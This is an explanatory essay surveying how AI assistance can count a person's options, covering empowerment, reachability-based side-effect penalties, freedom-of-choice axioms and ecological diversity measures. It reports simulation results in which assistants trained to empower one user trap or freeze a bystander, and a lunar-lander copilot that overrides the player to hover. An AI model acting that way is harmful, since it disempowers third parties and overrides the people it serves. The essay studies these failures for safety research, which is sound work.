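# Counting the meaningfully distinct options an AI leaves open for a person

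## What it means to count a person's options

Several AI safety proposals have an AI system choose its actions partly by how many different outcomes those actions leave a person able to bring about. Each such outcome is an option, and all the options open to a person at a given moment make up that person's option set. This approach is attractive because the system could be useful, or at least do little harm, without knowing what the person wants. But the number of options depends on how someone decides whether two outcomes count as different, and that decision can reverse which action looks best. Ecologists faced the same problem in measuring biodiversity, as did economists and philosophers in measuring freedom of choice.

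### Why count options at all

Most work on AI assistance takes the more direct approach of inferring a person's goal from what they say and do, then helping with that goal. The inference can go wrong because, as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out, people may pursue their stated goals poorly, not know their goals, or change their minds. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from the further worry that goals are non-identifiable, meaning that the same behaviour can fit several different goals.

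An assistant that guesses a person's goal wrongly can stop them from reaching it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, simulated a person standing in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each of the four sides, and an assistant that could move the blocks but could not see which square the person wanted to reach. One version of the assistant kept a running estimate of the goal. When it had only two candidate squares and one was the true goal, the person always got there. The person got there in half the trials when the assistant treated every square as a candidate, and in 55% when it had two candidates and neither was the true goal. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on the square the person was heading for. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck. Another version ignored goals and moved blocks to increase the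 number of distinct situations that could follow. With that assistant the person always arrived, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the goal-guessing assistant had two candidates that included the true goal.

When the list of candidate goals is short and correct, inferring the person's goal is quicker than counting their options and just as reliable. Counting is more useful when the list is long or wrong, but an assistant often can't tell which situation it is in.

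Language models can still misunderstand what a person wants. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting a credit-card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. They tested mid-sized open models on planning puzzles that hid part of the user's goal but showed the plan the user expected. No model asked a question unprompted. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest, recovered the complete goal in 52% of cases in its best domain and 12% in its worst, using the better of two prompts. Telling the models to ask questions helped greatly in some domains, so asking is a serious alternative to counting options, although it takes the user's time and attention. Models also have trouble when goals change during a conversation. *LLMs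 Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT 5.5 and three other models on school arithmetic problems fell steadily as a simulated user revealed, revised or switched the request more often.

### Two uses of the count

Option-based assistance means training or directing an AI to enlarge a person's option set instead of inferring the person's goal. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) proposed rewarding a helper for the number of states another agent can reach. In one of their tests, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, so the useful thing to do is stand there. Du and colleagues used empowerment, the greatest amount of information a person's actions can carry about the resulting state. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and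 colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming by training a language model to write the predictable stretches of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a small study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, which shows the approach working outside toy grids.

A side-effect penalty lowers an AI's reward when its actions reduce what can still be reached or achieved. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a robot that must get from one point to another quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. At each step the robot receives its task reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing. With $\beta$ set well, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs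 the few seconds saved by walking through it, but a robot told to make an omelette will still break the eggs. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) addresses the same concern in present-day agents that act through software tools, and provides a shared vocabulary for declaring how reversible a tool call is.

The two uses sometimes measure different parties' options. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the side-effects problem, raised the idea of penalising the AI's own empowerment, whereas Du and colleagues try to increase the person's. Heitzig and Potham object that the well-known penalties measure what the AI's actions foreclose from the AI's perspective, rather than what people can do. For example, a robot that can still enter every room may have locked its owner out of one.

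### State, policy, reachability

Both uses take their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. For example, a person at home could visit the library by the day's only bus, which runs nine days in ten. A state is a complete description, in the AI's model, of the world at one time. In one state, the person is at home, the library is open, and the bus has not come. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as walking to the stop. A transition is the step from a state and an action to the next state, which can depend on chance, as it does with the bus. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "go to the stop if the library is open, otherwise stay in".

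Reachability measures how well the best policy does at getting somewhere. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$, with $0<\gamma\le1$, discounts for delay. A run that never reaches $y$ contributes zero. With $\gamma=1$, only the chance of arriving matters, so the library's reachability is 0.9. With $\gamma=0.95$ and two steps, walking to the stop and riding the bus, it is $0.9\times0.95^2$, or about 0.81. If the assistant schedules a phone call the person can't miss for when the bus leaves, the library's reachability drops to zero.

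The work on side effects takes the maximum over the AI's policies, but counting a person's options requires taking it over the person's policies. Also, because a state is a complete description of everything in the model, moving a coffee cup makes a new state if the model includes the cup's position.

### What is and is not an option

An option is an outcome the person can bring about from the situation the AI leaves them in. Different actions can lead to the same outcome, so walking to the library and taking the bus there count as one option if all that matters is being in the library. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that controls four doors. Door D leads to the same place as door C, and door A is too small for the person to fit through. If the robot opens all four, the person can reach only two places.

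Door A is an item on a menu that the person cannot use. Such items are common, like a pool lane for someone who can't swim or a form in a language the applicant can't read. A menu can also be too long. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people choose imperfectly, so each added item makes every other item slightly harder to pick. Past a certain length, adding items lowers the model's measure of the person's power, which is based on the effective number of goals the person can attain.

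An outcome isn't an option for a person just because it might happen. Someone may end up at the pool because a friend decides to drive there. If everything a person could do leads to the same place, they have only one option, even if a lot is happening around them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) criticize measures based on which states remain accessible, because a state can stay accessible even when only other agents or outside forces bring it about. They instead measure how much the future depends on a bystander's own actions. In their simulated grids, assistants that learned to help a user reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.

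### The café set and the mixed set

Suppose an assistant is arranging someone's free afternoon and doesn't know what they will feel like doing. It can make one of two sets of bookings. The café set holds five tables in one café. The mixed set holds one place each at the café, the library and the swimming pool. The person can get to all three venues, can swim, and will choose one booking when the time comes.

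A plain count favours the five tables over the mixed set of three options, so an assistant that maximises the count books the tables. Most people would prefer the mixed set, because the library and the pool help anyone who turns out to want to read or swim, while the extra tables help only someone who cares where they sit.

Not everyone would prefer the three venues. A person who is certain to go to the café and badly wants the window table does better with the five tables. But an assistant that knew this would not need to count options. When the person's wishes are unknown, ranking three venues above five tables requires a judgement about which differences people tend to care about. A plain count doesn't include that judgement, though it is arithmetically correct, because sitting at table two and sitting at table three are distinct states that the person can reach by their own actions.

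### Four choices inside any count

Any count depends on what its units are, how much weight each unit carries, how it treats similarity between units, and how it combines the results into one number. A designer who doesn't consider one of these still makes a choice, usually by accepting the software's default.

The choice of unit can determine which set of options for the afternoon is larger. One set has five bookable places and the other has three, but the first has only one venue while the second has three. If we count complete states, both sets are enormous, and which is larger may depend on how many positions the model allows for a chair. One way to avoid this problem is to define the units by hand, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *OptionWorld*, a benchmark of language models as long-term personal assistants. They wrote eight simulated 60-day stretches of daily life, each with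 24 matters to deal with, such as protecting a pending pickup from a clinic. The main score, the option-preservation rate, is the share of matters in which the assistant kept a choice the user would otherwise lose, or resolved the issue. Six systems scored between 23.6% and 61.6%. The score is easy to interpret because people had already decided what counts as one matter, but an assistant in an unfamiliar household doesn't have that help.

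A plain count gives every unit a weight of one. But if the pool closes without notice on half of all afternoons, it seems fair to count it as half an option, which lowers the mixed set's count from 3 to 2.5. Weighting each option by how likely the person is to want it brings back some of the guessing about goals that counting was supposed to avoid.

Similarity is the choice that designers most easily overlook. Krakovna and colleagues give a general form that covers several side-effect penalties:

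$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(\text{baseline})-V_x(\text{current})\big)$$

Here $x$ indexes the units, $V_x$ is the value of a situation as measured by unit $x$ (for example, how reachable a certain state is), $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ turns each difference into a penalty. The formula lets a designer choose the units, the weights and the way of summarising a loss, but it doesn't account for how similar the units are. With equal weights, the penalty for losing five café tables is therefore five times the penalty for losing the only swimming pool. A designer could lower each table's weight by hand, but the right weight changes with which other tables are still free, while $w_x$ is fixed.

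When a plan's outcome is uncertain, the method used to combine the option counts across outcomes can change which plan ranks higher. Suppose one plan leaves the person with four options for certain, and another gives an equal chance of leaving them with one option or nine. Averaging the counts ranks the gamble higher, 5 to 4. Averaging the logarithms of the counts, as a measure in bits would, ranks the certain plan higher, 2 to about 1.6. Neither method is a mistake. The logarithm gives more weight to the fall from four options to one than to the rise from four to nine, and whether that is right depends on how bad it is to be left with no choice.

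### Species and sets of alternatives

The same problem arises outside AI. Nehring and Puppe open their survey, *Diversity*, by asking how much species diversity the Brazilian rain forest loses each year, and whether BMW offers a more diverse range of cars than Mercedes-Benz. They also ask a question from welfare economics, which is how wide a given range of life-styles is, if a person's well-being depends partly on that range. In each case, the task is to measure how varied a collection is when some of its items are more alike than others.

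An ecologist measuring diversity has to decide whether to count species or broader groups, and whether a rare species counts as much as a common one, which is the question behind a family of measures called Hill numbers. The ecologist also has to decide whether a whale and a rhinoceros, both mammals, are as diverse a pair as a whale and a shark. An economist comparing the freedom that two sets of alternatives give has to make the same choices about jobs or routes to work.

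Nehring and Puppe also distinguish two conceptions of diversity. On what they call the absolute conception, adding something to a collection can never make it less diverse, even if the addition is an exact copy of something already there. On the relative conception it can, because a collection made up mostly of copies is nearly uniform. The absolute conception seems to be the better fit for a person choosing freely, since someone with the mixed set who is offered four more café tables can ignore them and still go swimming. But this assumes the person can see every option. Nehring and Puppe imagine a tourist on an ecological trip who can take in only a few of the animals present, so each extra common one makes a rare one harder to spot. Similarly, if a person skims only the first few lines of a long list of suggestions, four more café tables near the top could keep them from noticing the pool.

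## Counting every reachable outcome once

In 1990, two economists derived the plain count from three assumptions that each sound reasonable, though the count may look too crude to take seriously because it ranks the five café tables above the café, the library and the pool. Empowerment, a measure that AI researchers took from information theory, ranks option sets in the same order whenever the result of each action is certain.

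### Three axioms and a theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank option sets by the freedom of choice they offer in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) explains in *Freedom of choice* that they deliberately left the person's preferences out of the ranking. They held that freedom has value apart from what the options are worth to the person.

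Write $A\succeq B$ for "set $A$ offers at least as much freedom as set $B$", $A\succ B$ for "more freedom", and $A\sim B$ for "the same freedom". The ranking must be transitive, so that if $A\succeq B$ and $B\succeq C$, then $A\succeq C$. Pattanaik and Xu added three axioms:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose. In symbols, $\{x\}\sim\{y\}$ for all $x$ and $y$.
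2. Strict monotonicity: two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so $\{x,y\}\succ\{x\}$.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. If $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A\succeq B$ exactly when $A\cup\{x\}\succeq B\cup\{x\}$.

Only one ranking satisfies all three:

$$A\succeq B \iff |A|\ge|B|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of options in $A$.

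The free afternoon shows how the axioms imply this result. Call the café tables $t_1$ to $t_5$, and let the café place in the mixed set be $t_1$. By the first axiom, $\{t_2\}\sim\{\text{library}\}$. By independence, we can add $t_1$ and $t_3$ to both sides, which gives $\{t_1,t_2,t_3\}\sim\{t_1,\text{library},t_3\}$. The same two steps swap $t_3$ for the pool, so three tables offer exactly as much freedom as three venues. We can turn any set into any other set of the same size by swapping one option at a time in this way, so all sets of the same size tie.

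Larger sets rank higher because of strict monotonicity, which gives $\{t_1,t_4\}\succ\{t_1\}$. Adding $t_2$ and $t_3$ to both sides puts four tables above three, and the same argument puts five above four. Since three tables tie with the three venues, the café set offers more freedom than the mixed set.

### The second car

Pattanaik and Xu called the rule the "naive principle of simply counting the number of available options" and did not offer the theorem as an argument for it. According to van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they regarded the theorem as a sort of impossibility result. If three plausible axioms lead to an implausible rule, at least one of the axioms must be rejected.

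In their example, the first axiom implies that someone who can only take the train has as much freedom as someone who can only drive a blue car. If each of them also gets a red car, Independence implies that they still have equal freedom, even though the first person can now choose between a train and a car, while the second can only choose between two colours of car.

The objection applies to Independence, under which an option adds the same amount to every set that lacks it, whatever else the set contains. The red car should add less to a set that already has a blue car, but the axiom rules this out. The other two axioms are compatible with the example, since a train alone and a blue car alone can still offer equal freedom, and two cars can still offer slightly more than one.

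The first axiom has a different problem. Klemisch-Ahlert imagines one option that guarantees a person enough food and full basic liberties, and another that means starvation and severe restrictions. Under the axiom, a set containing only the first option offers as much freedom as a set containing only the second. Without the axiom, we could give each option its own positive weight and rank sets by their total weight, and the ranking would still satisfy the other two axioms. Weights wouldn't solve the problem with the cars, though. The red car would have the same weight beside a blue car as beside a train, so the train and red car could rank above the two cars only if a train alone ranked above a blue car alone.

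Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential in a set if removing it leaves the person with less freedom. The plain count is the special case in which every option is essential in every set. So cancelling one of five café tables must reduce the person's freedom, and by the theorem it leaves them exactly as free as cancelling any other single booking in a set of five would.

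The axioms never mention similarity, but the plain count still makes an assumption about it. Van Hees replaced Independence with a version in which the gain from an added option depends on its distance from the options already in the set. The plain count satisfies the new axiom only if every two distinct options are equally far apart. This seems to me the clearest statement of what is wrong with the count as a general rule, because a red car is obviously more similar to a blue car than to a train.

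Van Hees notes that the philosopher Ian Carter rejects this objection, arguing against the view that the diversity of options affects freedom at all. Carter's position has some merit, since a law against red cars takes away a freedom even from people who own blue ones. But this shows only that the second car adds some freedom, which could still be less than the train adds.

### Empowerment

Pattanaik and Xu started from a given list of options. An AI system usually has no such list and has to work out which outcomes a person could bring about from the actions the person can take. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is one way to do this. *Empowerment* (2013) explains it at length.

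In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output, such as a telephone line. Its capacity is the greatest amount of information about the input that the output can carry. One bit is enough to tell apart two equally likely possibilities. For empowerment, the input is the person's actions, the channel is the world, and the output is the state that results. The empowerment of a person in state $s$ who will take $T$ actions is

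$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(\vec a\mid s)} I(\vec A_T;S_T\mid s)$$

with

$$I(\vec A_T;S_T\mid s)=H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid \vec A_T,s)$$

Here $\vec A_T$ is the sequence of actions, $S_T$ is the final state, and $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the final state before learning the person's actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is large when many final states are possible and the person's actions determine which one occurs.

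The maximum runs over all probability distributions $p$ that the person could use to pick a sequence of actions. This distribution is only used for the calculation and does not describe what the person will do. As *Empowerment* stresses, the measure concerns how the agent could affect the world, so someone who sits still can have high empowerment.

If the world is deterministic, meaning that each sequence of actions has one certain result, the formula reduces to a count. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof. Once the actions are known there is no uncertainty left about the final state, so the second term is zero. The first term can't exceed $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of reachable final states, because entropy is greatest when all the possibilities are equally likely. And the person could reach that limit by picking one sequence of actions for each reachable state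 and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Therefore

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\log_2 N$$

For the café set, $N=5$ and the empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. For the mixed set it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The logarithm rises with the count, so in a deterministic world empowerment ranks option sets exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does. The car-and-train objection therefore applies to empowerment too. When chance affects the results, empowerment can fall below the logarithm of the count.

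Empowerment improves on a count of actions because it counts different actions with the same result only once. Suppose a person on a large open grid can step in four directions or wait. In ten moves they have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences, but these lead to only 221 squares, so their empowerment is about 7.8 bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) proposes checking only a sample of the sequences, because their number grows exponentially with the number of moves and quickly makes exact calculation infeasible.

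Researchers have varied the definition since then. In the original version, the person commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance, and only the final state matters. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets the person react to what happens along the way and considers the whole path. In its deterministic examples, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. Walking to the library and taking the bus there would count as two options under this version but one under the original. A designer can also choose which parts of the final state count. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" picks out the components of the state that the agent seeks to control, and the measure excludes the rest.

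### Doors, blocks and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues turned empowerment into an objective for assistants in 2020. They trained an assistant by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The first term covers anything unrelated to the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets its weight.

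In their four-door example, the person wants to reach the place behind door C. A robot that tries to guess the goal mistakenly chooses B. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C, which gives the person two reachable places, or one bit of empowerment. Also opening A and D would double the number of open doors but leave empowerment at one bit.

The example works because C and D lead to exactly the same place. Suppose D led instead to a second room just like the one behind C. Being in that room would count as a new state because the person's position would be different, so opening D would raise their empowerment from $\log_2 2$ to $\log_2 3$, a gain of about 0.58 bits. A door to the garden would bring the same gain, because empowerment merges only identical outcomes and counts near-duplicates separately.

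For the grid of heavy blocks, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct situations that resulted. A person with blocks on all four sides can only stay put, so their empowerment is $\log_2 1=0$, and moving almost any block out of the way increases it. The simulated person headed straight for a randomly placed goal, and a trial counted as a failure if they had not reached it within 1,000 steps. There were 100 trials of each kind, some with the person in the centre and some with two blocks trapping them in a corner. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

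| Assistant | Person in the centre | Person in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55%, 3.3 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |
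| Knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.1 steps |

The figure of 2.27 steps for goal inference with every square as a candidate covers only the half of the trials that succeeded, so it may overstate how fast the method is. How much ignoring goals slowed the empowerment assistant depended heavily on where the person started. It took two and a half times as many steps as an assistant that knows the goal when the person started in the centre, but only 28% more when they started in a corner.

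Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. In the case where goal inference got stuck, switching to empowerment would make the assistant move the block off the goal, because the block reduces the number of squares the person can reach.

They also ran a study with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game where players fire a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. An AI copilot could change the player's inputs but couldn't see where the flags were. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that had a bonus for empowerment, without knowing how the two differed. The study was partly about speed, so the bonus used a quick stand-in for empowerment, the spread of the lander's final positions in ten random simulations.

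People landed successfully 17% of the time on average with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the copilot that had the bonus. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft without being told to. Players said it made parts of the game easier. They also rated their control over the lander higher on average, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some commented that they gained stability but lost some control of the side thrusters.

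The doubling in success is weaker evidence for counting options than it seems. Both copilots earned reward during training for landing at the right place, so both had some information about goals. The player and the copilot also steered the same craft, so the bonus measured what they could do together rather than what the player could do alone. When Du and colleagues set $c_{\text{emp}}$ too high, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and a landed one can't.

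### Learning the measure from experience

Simulating many possible futures becomes impractical in larger environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* addresses this with a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations, which learns from observed behaviour how much a person's actions affect what happens later.

The method changes what the assistant measures. Empowerment in the original sense uses the best possible distribution over actions, but the new method uses the person's actual behaviour. The paper calls the result effective empowerment:

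$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $a^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state at a random later time. Nearer times are more likely, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the likelihood falls off. The sum rewards the robot for leading the human into situations where the human's actions will matter later, as well as for increasing the human's influence now.

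To estimate this, the assistant trains three neural networks. One encodes the current state together with both parties' actions, another encodes the state and only the robot's action, and the last encodes a future state. Training teaches the networks to match each situation with the future that really followed it, and not with futures taken from other situations. The difference between the first two networks' match with a future state $g$ then estimates, up to a constant,

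$$\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^H)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

and the assistant uses this as its reward. If a person is equally likely to set off for the library or the pool, and always arrives, then setting off for the library doubles the probability of being there from one half to one. That is worth one bit. If a locked door means they end up at home whatever they do, their action changes nothing and the reward is zero.

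A person's habits therefore affect the score. Someone with the mixed set who chooses each venue a third of the time has 1.58 bits of effective empowerment over that choice. Someone with the same three bookings who always goes to the café has none, because knowing their action adds no information. This can be an advantage, since the assistant doesn't waste effort on places the person never goes. But the score no longer counts what the person could do, and keeping the pool available in case they change their mind doesn't raise it.

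The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and how well people achieve their goals. If $\mathcal{J}$ is the average reward that the person obtains, then for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. So raising effective empowerment raises a floor under the person's average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable in the long run, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states. The second assumption is a strong one. Under it, a wish to sit at table two rather than table three is as likely as a wish to swim rather than read, which is how the plain count treats them too.

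In the grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as the 2020 method, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The other test was *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant played in three kitchens with a simulated person that imitated human play. The table shows the average scores.

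| Kitchen | Successor representations | Inferring the person's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to it, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed the person's lead because this gave their choice of pot more effect.

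These results show that the idea can work when the assistant sees only images, which the 2020 method could not do. They don't show that it beats a good attempt at inferring goals, because the goal-inferring assistant scored about the same as random actions in two kitchens and far worse in the third. No real people took part, though later work on programming assistants by Ellis and colleagues did test the idea with people.

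### When someone else is in the room

All these experiments had one person and one assistant. With more people, a gain for one can be a loss for another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. It is an earlier version of the bystander study described above. Both people earned a reward for reaching a star, and both could stand on it at once, so one could win without the other losing. The assistant tried to help only the user and knew neither person's goal.

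They trained assistants with four different objectives: an estimate of empowerment, the stand-in from the lunar lander study, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of those states. In some grids the assistant had to walk up to a box and push it, and in others it could move any box from anywhere. In the four example grids, every objective led the assistant to help the user and reduce the bystander's influence.

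In one grid, the assistant pushed a box into a narrow hallway and left it there, trapping the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did so increasingly often as training went on. Its objective did not include the bystander, but freezing the bystander gave the user more room to move.

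A made-up example shows why counting only one person's options leads to this. Suppose the user can reach 4 places and the bystander 8. If the assistant pushes the box into the hallway, the user can reach 16 places and the bystander only 1. If it steps aside, the user can reach 16 and the bystander can still reach 8. The user's empowerment is 4 bits in both cases, so the assistant has no reason to prefer stepping aside. If it maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, stepping aside would score $4+3=7$ bits and pushing the box would score $4+0=4$ bits.

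Yang and colleagues tested that sum on 110 versions of the hallway grid, which they made by moving the key and the star. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway. An assistant that maximised the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them. The sum also requires the assistant to know what every bystander is able to do, which would be difficult in a hospital, for example.

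The figure of 106 out of 110 overstates how common the problem is, because the layout had a bottleneck by design and the user started out trapped. The later version's results across generated environments, where the lowest rate was 27%, are a better guide. Even 27% is high for an objective whose appeal is that it should do little harm when the assistant doesn't know anyone's goals.

### What the plain count gets right and wrong

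The plain count needs a model of what the person can do and where those actions lead, but it needs no list of goals, so it can't fail because the list is wrong. That is why the empowerment assistant never got stuck in the grid. Covering any square with a block lowered the count, whether or not the square was the goal.

But the grid was a favourable test for this count. The goal was a random square, so the number of squares the person could reach was a good guide to how likely they were to reach their goal. The count is a less reliable guide for a free afternoon, because few people have a goal that only table three can satisfy.

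Suppose the assistant has already booked the five tables and can make one more booking, either a sixth table or the pool. Either would raise the person's empowerment from $\log_2 5$ to $\log_2 6$, about 0.26 bits, so the count gives the assistant no reason to choose the pool. Anything else in its objective can then decide between them. If the pool costs slightly more, the assistant books the table. If it can book two more tables for the price of the pool, the tables raise empowerment more than the pool does.

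Giving similar options less weight than distinct ones would correct this mistake, but it wouldn't help when a person wants to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. Even if the lost destinations differ as much as a beach and a mountain, an assistant would be wrong to obstruct the decision in order to maximise the family's options.

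## Weighting options by likelihood and reliability

The plain count adds one for the pool whether it opens every afternoon or one afternoon in ten, and whether or not the person would ever go. Counting species has the same weakness. Leinster (2020) points out in *Entropy and diversity* that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so there is arguably only one species in effect. Ecologists argued for decades about how a measure should account for how common each species is, and AI researchers have borrowed some of the same formulas to measure options.

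### Richness against evenness

Leinster compares two communities of birds. Community A has four species, but most of the birds belong to one of them. Community B has only the other three species, in equal numbers. A has greater richness, which is the number of species, while B has greater evenness, which is how equally the birds are spread over the species. Which community is more diverse depends on how much weight we give richness relative to evenness.

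By 1970, ecologists had many indices that combined the number of species with how evenly individuals were spread among them. In *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, Hurlbert (1971) argued that none of these could be called the right one. Nobody had defined diversity unequivocally, so there was no objective way to weight the two components, and Hurlbert doubted that anyone would find one. Two reasonable indices could rank the same communities in opposite orders. Some of the most popular indices came from information theory, and Hurlbert complained that no one had explained what significance a "number of bits per individual" had for the animals.

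Hurlbert advised dropping the word "diversity" and measuring things with a direct biological meaning, such as the number of species an animal would expect to meet in $n$ random encounters. Even with this measure, which of two communities ranks higher can depend on $n$. An animal in a community with a few common species and many rare ones can expect to meet fewer species in ten encounters than it would in another community, but more in a thousand.

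Another of Hurlbert's measures was the chance that two individuals who meet at random belong to different species. If $p_i$ is the share of individuals in species $i$, this chance is $1-\sum p_i^2$. Its scale is awkward because ten equally common species give 0.90 and a hundred give 0.99. Hurlbert therefore also calculated how many equally common species would give the same chance, which is $1/\sum p_i^2$. This converts 0.90 to 10 and 0.99 to 100. The result is an effective number, meaning the number of equally weighted, wholly distinct kinds that would give the same score.

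### Hill numbers

In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill showed that Hurlbert's effective number, the plain count and a measure based on entropy all belong to one family:

$${}^qD=\left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The larger $q$ is, the less rare kinds count. At $q=0$, the Hill number is the richness, which is the number of kinds present. At $q=2$, it is $1/\sum p_i^2$. The formula is undefined at $q=1$, but its limit there is the exponential of the entropy, $\exp(-\sum p_i\ln p_i)$. As $q$ grows without limit, the Hill number approaches one divided by the largest share.

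Suppose we give the café a weight of 0.8 and the library and the pool 0.1 each, leaving open for now where these weights come from. At $q=0$ the mixed set scores 3. At $q=1$ the entropy is $-0.8\ln0.8-0.2\ln0.1\approx0.639$, and the score is its exponential, about 1.89. At $q=2$ the sum of the squared weights is $0.64+0.01+0.01=0.66$, and the score is $1/0.66$, about 1.52.

| Set and weights | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | very large $q$ |
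|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café 0.8, library 0.1, pool 0.1 | 3 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Library 0.5, pool 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Five café tables, 0.2 each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each row is a diversity profile, the Hill number as a function of $q$. If one profile lies above another everywhere, the choice of $q$ can't change their ranking. The profiles of the first two sets cross at about $q=0.85$, so the three venues rank above the two for someone who cares about rare options and below them for someone who cares mainly about common ones.

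Hill numbers gave ecologists a common unit, and Jost (2006) defended Hill numbers against Hurlbert's conclusion in *Entropy and diversity*. Jost argued that ecologists had confused diversity with the indices used to measure it, a mistake like putting a sphere's radius into an equation that calls for its volume. A community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one with 8, but its entropy is only a third higher, at 4 bits compared with 3.

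Empowerment is easy to misread in the same way. If an assistant's action cuts a person's empowerment from 10 bits to 9 in a deterministic world, the person has lost 512 of 1,024 options, even though the loss looks like a tenth.

Jost used data on butterflies in the canopy and understory of a South American rain forest to show how large such errors can be. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer as in the other. A popular similarity measure divides the average diversity index of the two layers by the index of the whole forest. The layers came out 95% similar when the index was the chance that two butterflies drawn at random belong to different species, but only 59% similar with effective numbers, close to the 50% for two layers with no species in common.

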